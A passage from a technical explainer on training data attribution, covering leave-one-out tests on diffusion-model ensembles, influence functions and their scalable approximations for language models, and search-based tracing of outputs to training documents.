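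This experiment differed from the others in two ways. Dai and Gifford divided the 59,984 training digits into 190 random groups of about 316 and removed a whole group at a time. That makes the result stronger, because for every digit there is a version of the ensemble that never trained on it or on about 315 others and still draws exactly the same picture. But each of the 20 members trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off only about two of them. A picture is far more likely to stay the same after that than after the loss of half the ensemble.

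### Why removing a lookalike can change nothing

In ensembles with small training sets, removing the training image most similar to a generated image usually changed the generated image more than removing most other training images did. With large training sets, the effect of removing the most similar image ranked little higher than that of removing a random one. For some digits generated by the ensemble trained on 8,192 images, Dai and Gifford found a very close match in the training data, but removing it made no visible difference to the digit.

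Part of the reason is that a bigger collection contains a closer match for almost anything. Among thousands of handwritten 1s, some will closely resemble any newly generated 1, whether or not they influenced it. And if the closest match is left out of training, the model can learn the same shape from the rest, much as phrase B in the ten-record example survives the loss of one of its five copies.

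This can happen without near-duplicates, unlike in the experiments on text. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) filtered a collection of celebrity photographs for duplicates, split it into two sets with no image in common, and trained a model on each. With up to 100 photographs per set, the models reproduced their own training images. With 100,000 per set, the two models generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and the faces no longer resembled any training photograph. If replacing all 100,000 photographs barely alters a face, removing one should not alter it much either. The result supports Dai and Gifford's conclusion for single models, at a size where Dai and Gifford had only ensembles.

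The agreement has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that the outputs of two models trained in this way diverge when the models are given photographs with only a little noise added. Some of the fine detail in a generated face may therefore depend on the training set, even if the broad structure doesn't depend on any particular photograph.

Dai and Gifford's 2026 paper measures the gap between resemblance and effect with a false attribution rate. They attribute a generated picture to the nearest training image, remove that image's influence, generate the picture again, and check whether the same image is still the nearest. If it is, the image was not necessary for the resemblance. To allow for accidental changes, they divide the share of attributions that survive this removal by the share that survive the removal of a random other image. If these shares were 60%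 and 80%, the false attribution rate would be 75%. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothes, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

Ensembles trained on artworks showed a similar contrast. One picture from an ensemble trained on 50,000 works most closely matched an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. When the training set had 1,336 works, one picture most closely matched a painting possibly by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's work changed the picture considerably.

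### How far the ensemble distorts the measurement

Gifford told MIT that the method was the first exact one for deletion on this scale (*When AI art has no author*, 2026). It is exact in that the remaining members never trained on the removed image. It does not show exactly what the ensemble would have generated if the image had never been in the data, because the ensemble would then still have had all 22 members.

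Losing members can change a picture no matter which training image is removed. In the 2023 paper, Dai and Gifford trained seven members on seven kinds of digit, using each kind to train three members. Removing the kind of digit shown in a picture turned it into a different digit 93% of the time, but removing another kind also did so 43% of the time. They could not determine how much of the 43% was real influence and how much came from cutting the ensemble to four members. This distortion exaggerates influence, so it makes a small radius more convincing.

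Averaging has the opposite effect. Suppose the members trained on an image estimate a pixel's noise at 1.0 and the others estimate it at 0.8. If half the members trained on the image, the ensemble's estimate is 0.9, and it falls to 0.8 when those members are switched off. The change is 0.1, although training on the image made a difference of 0.2 to each member's estimate. In the black-and-white experiment, where a tenth of the members trained on each group of images, the change would be 0.02. Removing an image from a single model trained on everything could therefore have a larger effect than removing it from an ensemble.

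Both distortions may also affect the measured rate at which the radius falls. Models trained on different halves of a small collection disagree more than models trained on halves of a large one, so losing half of the models should have a larger effect when the collection is small. Some of the fall in the radius is therefore probably due to the models agreeing more as the collection grows. The 1,282 single models confirm that the radius also falls without an ensemble, but only from 256 to 1,024 images, so the rate at larger sizes is less certain.

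Reusing the noise raises a separate difficulty, because shared noise can itself make two models' images similar. Many samplers add fresh noise after each denoising step, and Dai and Gifford reuse this as well as the starting noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested how much each contributes to the similarity, using the face models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had trained on separate data. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for images that are identical apart from overall brightness and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different, whereas changing the starting noise made little difference. Even two models trained on separate sets of 500 butterfly pictures gave similar images when they shared the added noise.

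Two models can therefore produce much the same picture even without large training sets, partly because the noise determines so much of it. This does not explain why the radius shrinks with more data, since Dai and Gifford reused the same noise at every training-set size. But it does limit what a radius means, because each radius describes only the picture produced from one particular sequence of noise. As the 2023 paper points out, removing an image could completely change that picture while leaving the model just as likely to produce the original from other noise. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a picture at all needs to know that likelihood, which the radius does not measure.

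### No single cause, but perhaps a group

A generated picture that stays largely the same when any one training image is removed may still depend heavily on a group of images, just as phrase B depends on its five copies together. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, a picture became visibly distorted when the model was retrained without the 1,000 images ranked most influential for it.

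Dai and Gifford accept this in their 2026 paper and limit their claim to single images, people and artists. Their tests with 96 and 190 groups also do not rule out that several training examples together shape an output, because the groups were random and a random group of 316 digits will rarely contain all the digits that resemble a given picture.

They conjecture that attribution weakens because large collections repeat the same features. If so, removing near-duplicates from the training data could make single images easier to identify as causes, even though it usually reduces copying. They expect the same pattern in other kinds of model, but have not tested language models.

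The paper also suggests that an unattributable picture could count as evidence against "access", which someone claiming copyright infringement normally has to establish. That inference is weak if other people's images also contain traces of the work. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai says that a model trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* could still generate something like it if the data contained traces such as parodies, but calls the case speculative. Removing the painting would then change little, although the parodies would not exist without it.

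A low average radius also doesn't rule out copying in a particular case. Dai and Gifford note that earlier researchers extracted near-identical copies of training images from commercial-scale models trained on about a billion images, at a rate of around one in a million generated images.

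## Estimating influence from gradients in large language models

Withholding records takes hundreds of training runs, far too many for a large language model. Gradient methods estimate what removing a record would have changed, using only one trained model or a few saved copies of it. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. The best-known gradient method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang borrowed from statistics.

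### Deriving the influence function

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start from a model whose training minimises the average loss over N records:

J(θ) = (1/N) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and θ* for their values at the minimum of J, where its gradient is zero. The derivation has four steps.

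1. Change the weight of one record z slightly, so that training minimises J(θ) + (ε/N) · L(z, θ). Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0, and removing the record to ε = −1.
2. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ. At θ* + Δ, the gradient of J is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The extra term contributes (ε/N) · g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z.
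3. The two must add up to zero at the new minimum, so Δ = −(ε/N) · H⁻¹g_z. For removal, this is Δ = (1/N) · H⁻¹g_z.
4. The loss on a query q changes by the query's own gradient, g_q, times the movement of the parameters:

change in loss on q when z is removed ≈ (1/N) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

If the result is positive, removing z raises the loss on the query, so z was helping. The same formula works for any other measure of the model's behaviour, with that measure's gradient in place of g_q.

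The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. Where many training examples constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and removing one example moves the parameter very little.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a program estimates the price of a meal by adding a main course price, a, and a dessert price, b. Its training data are eight receipts for only a main course, averaging $10, and two for only a dessert, at $3 and $7. If the loss is half the squared error, training gives a = 10 and b = 5, so the program estimates $15 for a full meal.

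One of the main courses cost $14. The gradient of the loss on that receipt is (10 − 14, 0), or (−4, 0), and the gradient for the $7 dessert is (0, −2). Eight of the ten receipts involve a and two involve b, so the Hessian is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.2, and its inverse is diagonal with entries 1.25 and 5. The estimate for a full meal is a + b, which has the gradient (1, 1).

Removing the $14 main course should therefore change the estimate by (1/10) × 1.25 × (−4), or −$0.50. Removing the $7 dessert should change it by (1/10) × 5 × (−2), or −$1.00.

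| Receipt removed | Gradient product without the inverse Hessian | Influence function | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 main course | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| $7 dessert | −0.20 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Multiplying the gradients without the inverse Hessian ranks the receipts in the wrong order. The influence function correctly ranks the dessert receipt first, because only one other receipt gives information about the price of a dessert. But it predicts only half of the actual change, because the formula is accurate for small changes in weight and removing one of two dessert receipts is a large change. The error is much smaller for the main course, where seven similar receipts remain.

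### Making the inverse affordable

The Hessian in this example has four entries. For GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up about 60 petabytes. It also might not have a usable inverse, because the loss of a real network can be flat or curve downwards in some directions.

The usual substitute is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is the gradient for one training record and λ is a small positive number. This matrix has positive curvature in every direction, so it always has an inverse. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that too small a λ makes the estimates much less accurate, and that there is usually no ground truth to tune it against. Most programs also ignore interactions between the network's layers.

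A single layer of GPT2-small that connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 5.6 trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates this matrix using one matrix for the inputs, one for the outputs and a correction for each weight, which together contain about 12 million numbers.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the most influential passages tended to be related to the query in meaning rather than wording. But a passage's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's.

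EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute, but each new set of queries still requires recomputing the gradient for every training record. The alternative is to compute these gradients once and store them in compressed form. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, projects the whole gradient at once. LoGRA, a later method, treats a layer's gradient as a table with a row for each output and a column for each input, and reduces the number of both rows and columns.

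The stored gradients still take up a lot of space. When LoGRA shortened each side to an eighth of its length, the gradients for 119 million tokens of Wikipedia text took up 575 GiB, or about 5,000 bytes per token. Loading them from disk took 96% of the query time. Longer projections give better attributions, but they need more storage and a larger curvature matrix.

### Rough copies of larger gradients

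*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces both requirements. If each side of the 768-by-3,072 layer shrinks to a quarter, a record's gradient for that layer is a table of 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates this table as the product of one column of 768 numbers and one row of 192, so it stores 960 numbers, about 150 times fewer. Adding more column-row pairs improves the approximation but takes proportionally more space.

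A single pair is a crude approximation, capturing only 30–38% of a typical gradient's squared size in GPT2-small, but it saves space that can be used for larger projections. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a rough copy of a large projected gradient gave better attributions than an exact copy of a small one.

They save memory on the curvature matrix by keeping only the directions in which the training gradients vary most. The program divides by the curvature plus λ along these directions and by λ alone along the others. Omitting the curvature along those other directions makes little difference if it is small compared with λ.

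To compare the methods, Li and colleagues trained GPT2-small on 100 random halves of the Wikipedia text, five times each. They then calculated the LDS for 487 passages that were not in the training data.

| Method | LDS | Storage for gradients | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | None (2.1 GiB for curvature) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, 32 pairs | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
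| LoGRA, long projection | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, shorter projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, one pair | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Plain gradient products | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Plain gradient products scored 0.058 and the better LoGRA run scored 0.312, using projections of the same length. The difference therefore comes from the curvature, which also determined the order of the two receipts. TrackStar, a related method for tracing facts, scored 0.262 with the same storage.

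The column-and-row approximation accounts for most of LoRIF's shortfall against EK-FAC. Without it, LoRIF scored 0.388, but the gradients took up 2,298 GiB. The times in the table exclude preparation, which took about seven hours for EK-FAC, six for the better LoRIF run and 37 minutes for the better LoGRA run. LoRIF's advantage is clearest when storage is limited, since one pair comes close to the shorter LoGRA projection while using about a ninth of the space.

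### Tests on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

Retraining hundreds of models is infeasible at this scale, so Li and colleagues used a test called tail-patch, which needs less compute. They trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked training records for a query, then measured how much the probability of the query text rose.

They tested OLMo-3-7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and Apertus-70B with 3.8 million. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. The queries were each model's own answers to 1,000 prompts from a different dataset.

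| Model | Method | Tail-patch score (%) | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Plain gradient products | 0.411 | 1,639 GiB | 781 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 0.546 | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, shorter projection | 0.495 | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, longer projection | 0.986 | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 0.177 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds |
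| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, shorter projection | 0.262 | 334 GiB | 223 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, longer projection | 0.391 | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

The two models' scores are not comparable because the extra step used 8 records for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, with different learning rates. Within each model, LoRIF with the longer projection clearly beats LoGRA.

A good tail-patch score shows that more training on the chosen records would make the output more likely, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them, since it might have learned the same thing from other records. The test also probably favours gradient methods, because the extra step is itself a gradient update. Plain gradient products reach three quarters of LoGRA's tail-patch score on OLMo, but less than a fifth of its LDS on GPT2-small. However, Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores and LDS rise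 together across gradient methods on GPT2-small, which supports using tail-patch to compare these methods with each other.

They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how relevant the top-ranked record was to each query. For Apertus-70B, Haiku judged 16% of LoRIF's choices completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGRA's. Relevance matters to someone who wants to read the records, but it is not evidence that a record influenced the model's output.

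The tests on these two models covered only fine-tuning examples, not text from pretraining, which is the first and by far the largest stage of training. For Apertus-70B, computing the gradients for at most two billion tokens took at least 180 hours on two processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take the two processors more than ten years, although the work is easy to split among many machines.

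### The direct leave-one-out test

Li and colleagues also checked their scores against actual removals, on a much smaller scale. They chose 50 passages at random from a set of 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text. They trained GPT2-small once on the full set and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the chosen passages each time. They did these 51 runs with each of 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random choices), for a total of 2,550 runs.

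For each seed, all 51 runs started from the same parameters and used the passages in the same order. Removing a passage left its batch one short, and the other passages stayed in their original batches. For each of 487 queries, the researchers averaged the change in loss over the seeds and compared the ranking of the 50 changes with the ranking of the scores. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

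The 95% confidence intervals, 0.385–0.408 and 0.353–0.377, do not overlap, but they reflect only the choice of queries, and a different set of 50 passages might have produced a different gap. Noise in the measured changes could also explain part of the difference between 0.397 and a perfect 1, even after averaging over 50 seeds.

With a correlation of this size, scores are a poor guide to the effects of individual records. If scores and true effects have a joint normal distribution, the higher-scoring record of a pair has the larger effect about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The top-ranked of 50 records would be the most helpful about one time in ten. The scores are therefore far too unreliable for telling a writer that a particular article led to a particular output, or for dividing payments among authors.

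Errors partly cancel out in large groups, so the same scores are more useful for choosing thousands of records at a time. To test this, Li and colleagues took each of ten queries, removed its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked records from the full set of 232,585, and retrained with three seeds. They then measured perplexity on the query (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better).

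| Records removed | Change in perplexity, highest-ranked by LoRIF | Change in perplexity, lowest-ranked by LoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortens training, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two runs in each row, because they had the same number of training steps and their perplexities changed in opposite directions. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter of the data improved the model's predictions for the query. LoGRA's results were within 0.4 of these in every case, so LoRIF's higher LDS made little practical difference.

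### Where the formula departs from retraining

The derivation of influence functions requires that training reach a minimum and that the minimum be unique. Large language models meet neither condition. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues showed that influence functions in neural networks estimate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the result of retraining. Roughly, this function describes the effect of adjusting the trained model to fit one training example less well while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. Retraining starts from scratch and can produce a quite different model.

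Deng and colleagues describe another problem, which matters particularly for memorisation. Influence functions tend to give low scores to records that the model predicts confidently, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero when a record is predicted almost perfectly. But the model may predict a record so well only because it trained on it, in which case the true memorisation score is high. A ranking by influence functions could therefore miss some of the most strongly memorised records. The leave-one-out test on GPT2-small does not address this problem, since all its queries were new text.

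One response, unrolled differentiation, follows the actual course of training instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. It traces how a slight change in a record's weight at one step would have affected every later step. In a direction with curvature σ, a step with learning rate (step size) η multiplies an earlier change in the model's parameters by 1 − ησ. Later training therefore erases changes in directions of high curvature and preserves them in flat ones.

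Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step. When Bae and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper, the largest model they knew of that anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Instead of dividing by the curvature σ, it multiplies by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) ÷ σ

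where K is the number of steps in the segment. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this is almost exactly 1 where the curvature is 1, the same as for an influence function. Where the curvature is 0.001, an undamped influence function would multiply by 1,000 but SOURCE multiplies by about 10, because 100 small steps cannot move a parameter very far along a nearly flat slope. Adding a damping term of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, to the curvature has a similar effect. This gives a reason for the λ in the Gauss-Newton matrix, and a way to choose it.

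Unlike an ordinary influence function, SOURCE can also separately estimate the effects of records from an early stage of training, such as pretraining. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE needed about six times as much compute as an influence function with EK-FAC. They report that, on models with up to 120 million parameters, it predicted the effects of removing groups of records better than earlier methods. The advantage was greatest for models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages.

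### When random seeds matter more than the record

Retraining noise can hide the effect of removing one record. Several earlier studies found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out results poorly and took this as a failure of the method. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method should predict how removing a record would shift the distribution of models that training might produce, and checking such a prediction takes many training runs.

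They point out that this range can change even if the average does not. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one record moved the average prediction the most. Removing a different record moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. Defining influence as a difference between averages gives the second record a low score, even though a developer who wants consistent training results would want to find it.

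Mlodozeniec and colleagues also answer part of the objection about minima. They prove that, if training continues long enough with a shrinking learning rate, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function, apart from changes in completely flat directions. The proof needs several technical conditions but does not require a unique minimum. On a small task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training. This shows that the influence function, which takes less computation, can match the unrolled estimate, but not that either matches the effect of retraining. The result is also less relevant to language models that make only one or a few passes through their data.

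### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids seed noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the records, so that the same data always produces the same model. It then estimates how different data would have changed this particular model, rather than an average model.

The program calculates the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every record's weight. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it adds up the contributions of the records in that batch and carries the gradient back to the previous set of parameters. It saves only some of these parameter sets and recomputes the rest as needed.

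The predictions are very accurate. After removing a random 1% of the training data, Ilyas and Engstrom obtained an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. Earlier gradient methods scored about 0.25 on the images and no better than chance on Gemma. These scores are not comparable with LoRIF's 0.343, which comes from removing half the data and averaging over seeds. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the formula still relies on a first-order approximation.

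Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Answering 500 queries would therefore take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 400 to score two million documents. The method also requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard recipes don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point usually solves this, but then the method cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

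Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread the cost over many queries. A single backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so they chose a small number of combinations and estimated the individual scores from those. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on short stories and attributed 500 queries:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS with 1% of the data removed |
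|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues' SPELL | 100 | 0.545 |
| Chen and colleagues' SPELL | 50 | 0.393 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes therefore loses nearly half the accuracy. SPELL also needs a forward pass through training for each backward one, so it saves less computation than the table indicates.

Most of these successes involve fine-tuning or small image classifiers. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, but a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.22 with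 one seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance in a test with 12 subsets.

Attribution worked well over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on four stretches of 100 steps each in a 152-million-parameter model and obtained LDS values between 0.86 and 0.99. Plain gradient products from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same test.

But these accurate rankings apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of training data with other seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms, the rank correlations with the original scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would in principle give the expected influence, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest. But if rankings differ this much between runs, the average would need a great many runs to stabilise, and most single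 blocks might have very little influence on average.

Patterns across types of data were much more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were between 2.1 and 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so their average scores were close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. When they instead removed the same number of random blocks, it solved 148. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the format.

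## Matching generated text to documents by search

Search needs only the text of the training data, whereas gradient methods have to run the model on every training record. A program uses a generated passage as a query to find training documents with the same wording, keywords or meaning. If a model writes "Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair", an exact search finds pages that contain that phrase. A keyword search also finds pages with the same unusual words in another order, and a search by meaning can find a page about "the city's observation tower" and "the exposition". None of these searches measures what the model would have written without the matching document.

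### Exact matches in OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search system from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past a full stop or line break, or begin or end partway through a word.
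2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To measure distinctiveness, multiply together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data. The lowest products win.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the keywords they share with the prompt and response.

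Step 2 can rank a short phrase above a longer one. If three tokens each make up a thousandth of the data, the product of their frequencies is one in a billion. If six tokens each make up a twentieth, the product is about 16 in a billion, so the three-token phrase ranks first because its product is lower.

Step 1 would be far too slow if the program had to read through the training data for every response, so it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the training data is "the red fox ran to the red barn" and the response is "the red fox slept". In the sorted list, the response would go between "the red fox ran to the red barn" and "to the red barn". Alphabetical order puts texts with the same opening next to each other, so one of these two neighbours must begin with the longest match, which here is "the red fox".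 The program repeats the lookup from each later word of the response. Starting from "red" gives "red fox", which the program discards because it lies inside the first match.

Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the remaining list. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds on average.

The user sees the response with the matching stretches highlighted, beside a panel of documents. Each document appears as an 80-token snippet that the user can expand to 500 tokens. Most pretraining documents also link to the original web page. Colours show how relevant each document is to the whole conversation. The language model GPT-4o rated 63% of the top documents as being on the right topic.

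Liu and colleagues expect documents with matching text to be influential, but they warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as a citation that supports it. A long and unusual match is good evidence that the model learned the words from its training data. But if fifty pages contain the phrase, the match alone can't establish which of them influenced the output. Short matches are weaker evidence, since models can produce short stretches of text that weren't in their training data, as Cooper and colleagues found.

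Matches can also cluster in the less important parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, which would explain some of the difference.

A small edit can break an exact match, which is a particular problem for code because a model can copy a program and rename its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to pick the 100 snippets most similar to the query, then ranks them by the short sequences of characters they share with it. In tests on code with some repeated words replaced by random strings, this method ranked the true source up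 to 5.4% better than comparing character sequences alone, for fragments of 60 tokens or more.

### Searching by keywords and by meaning

The usual keyword method is BM25, which OLMoTrace also uses in step 5. It scores a document by the query words it contains, ignoring their order. Rare words add more to the score, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

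In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built embedding search into Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model. They divided its training data into about 11 billion chunks and stored an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each. To trace an output, a program averages Steerling's internal activity over each chunk of the output. A small network converts each average into an embedding that can be compared with the stored ones, and the program returns the training chunks with the closest embeddings. The compressed index takes up 808 GB.

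Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They argue that the results are still meaningful if the search measures similarity in the model's own representations. Their index only partly meets that condition, because a separate embedding model produced the stored embeddings and the small network learned to imitate them.

They tested the index by using 1,000 of its own chunks as queries, and 96.8% of them appeared in their own top ten results. This shows that compression does little damage, but it is no evidence that the chunks found for a new output influenced that output.

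### A benchmark with known sources

We can check whether search finds the true source of a text only if we already know that source. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine existing language models on the articles and asked each model five short questions about every article. The search methods then had to find the article behind each answer.

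FakeWiki makes it harder to trace an answer to its source article by matching distinctive wording. The answers are short phrases, and paraphrases of an article, or new articles that place the same facts in a different setting, also count as correct matches. FakeWiki also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts in the answers. If an article says where an invented botanist died, its anti-document might describe the same botanist without the place of death. Each question also has four altered versions, which disguise it with substituted words, a role-play scenario, irrelevant filler or indirect phrasing.

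The table shows how often a correct document was among the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The first column of results uses the best of eleven existing search methods for each model and type of question.

| Question | Best existing method (%) | SteerFuse (%) | ScoringModel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Substituted words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
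| Irrelevant filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

ScoringModel is a small network that learns from answers with known sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong sources. Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. It leads by a wide margin, but someone auditing an ordinary model would rarely have thousands of answers with known sources to train it on. SteerFuse, which needs no such training, combines embedding search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity as it processes each document. About 96% of the gain from combining them comes from the embedding search.

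The choice of query also strongly affects the results. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one embedding method found the source 33.3% of the time when it searched with the question and answer together, and 4.3% with the answer alone. When words in the question were substituted, it found the source 13.4% of the time with both and 37.3% with the answer alone. A method that compares overlapping word sequences almost never found the source, probably because the answers were so short. The eleven existing methods did not include BM25.

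FakeWiki defines the source as the article behind the question, whether or not removing that article would change the model's answer.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the documents that state a fact are also the ones that most affect a model's answer. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and ranked all the passages for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

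Their own gradient method, TrackStar, scales every gradient to the same length so that long documents don't dominate the ranking. They compared it with BM25 and Gecko, an embedding method, by measuring how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact, as judged by another language model. They also ran the tail-patch test, with one extra training step on each retrieved passage.

| Method | Top ten includes a passage stating the fact (%) | Tail-patch score (%) |
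|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5 | 2.11 |
| Plain gradient products | 1.5 | 0.04 |

BM25 was the best at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. Search errors do not explain the difference, because TrackStar's choices also did better than correct labels in a second experiment. This experiment used Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. Training on the sentences labelled with the right fact scored 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

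Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about another man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen general associations, for example between names and countries, which the model uses when it hasn't learned the particular fact. Other passages were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac. The retrieved passages stated the fact more often as models grew larger and were trained for longer.

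Tail-patch scores probably favour gradient methods, as in the tests of LoRIF, and they don't show that the model originally learned its facts from these passages. For the most common facts, the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact less often. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned these facts early, so their gradients had become small by the end of training.

Search needs much less storage per token than gradient-based attribution at this scale. TrackStar's gradients took up 87 TB for 160 billion tokens of text, while OLMoTrace keeps its index for nearly 30 times as much text on 40 TB of disks.

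### Keyword search against gradients in small models

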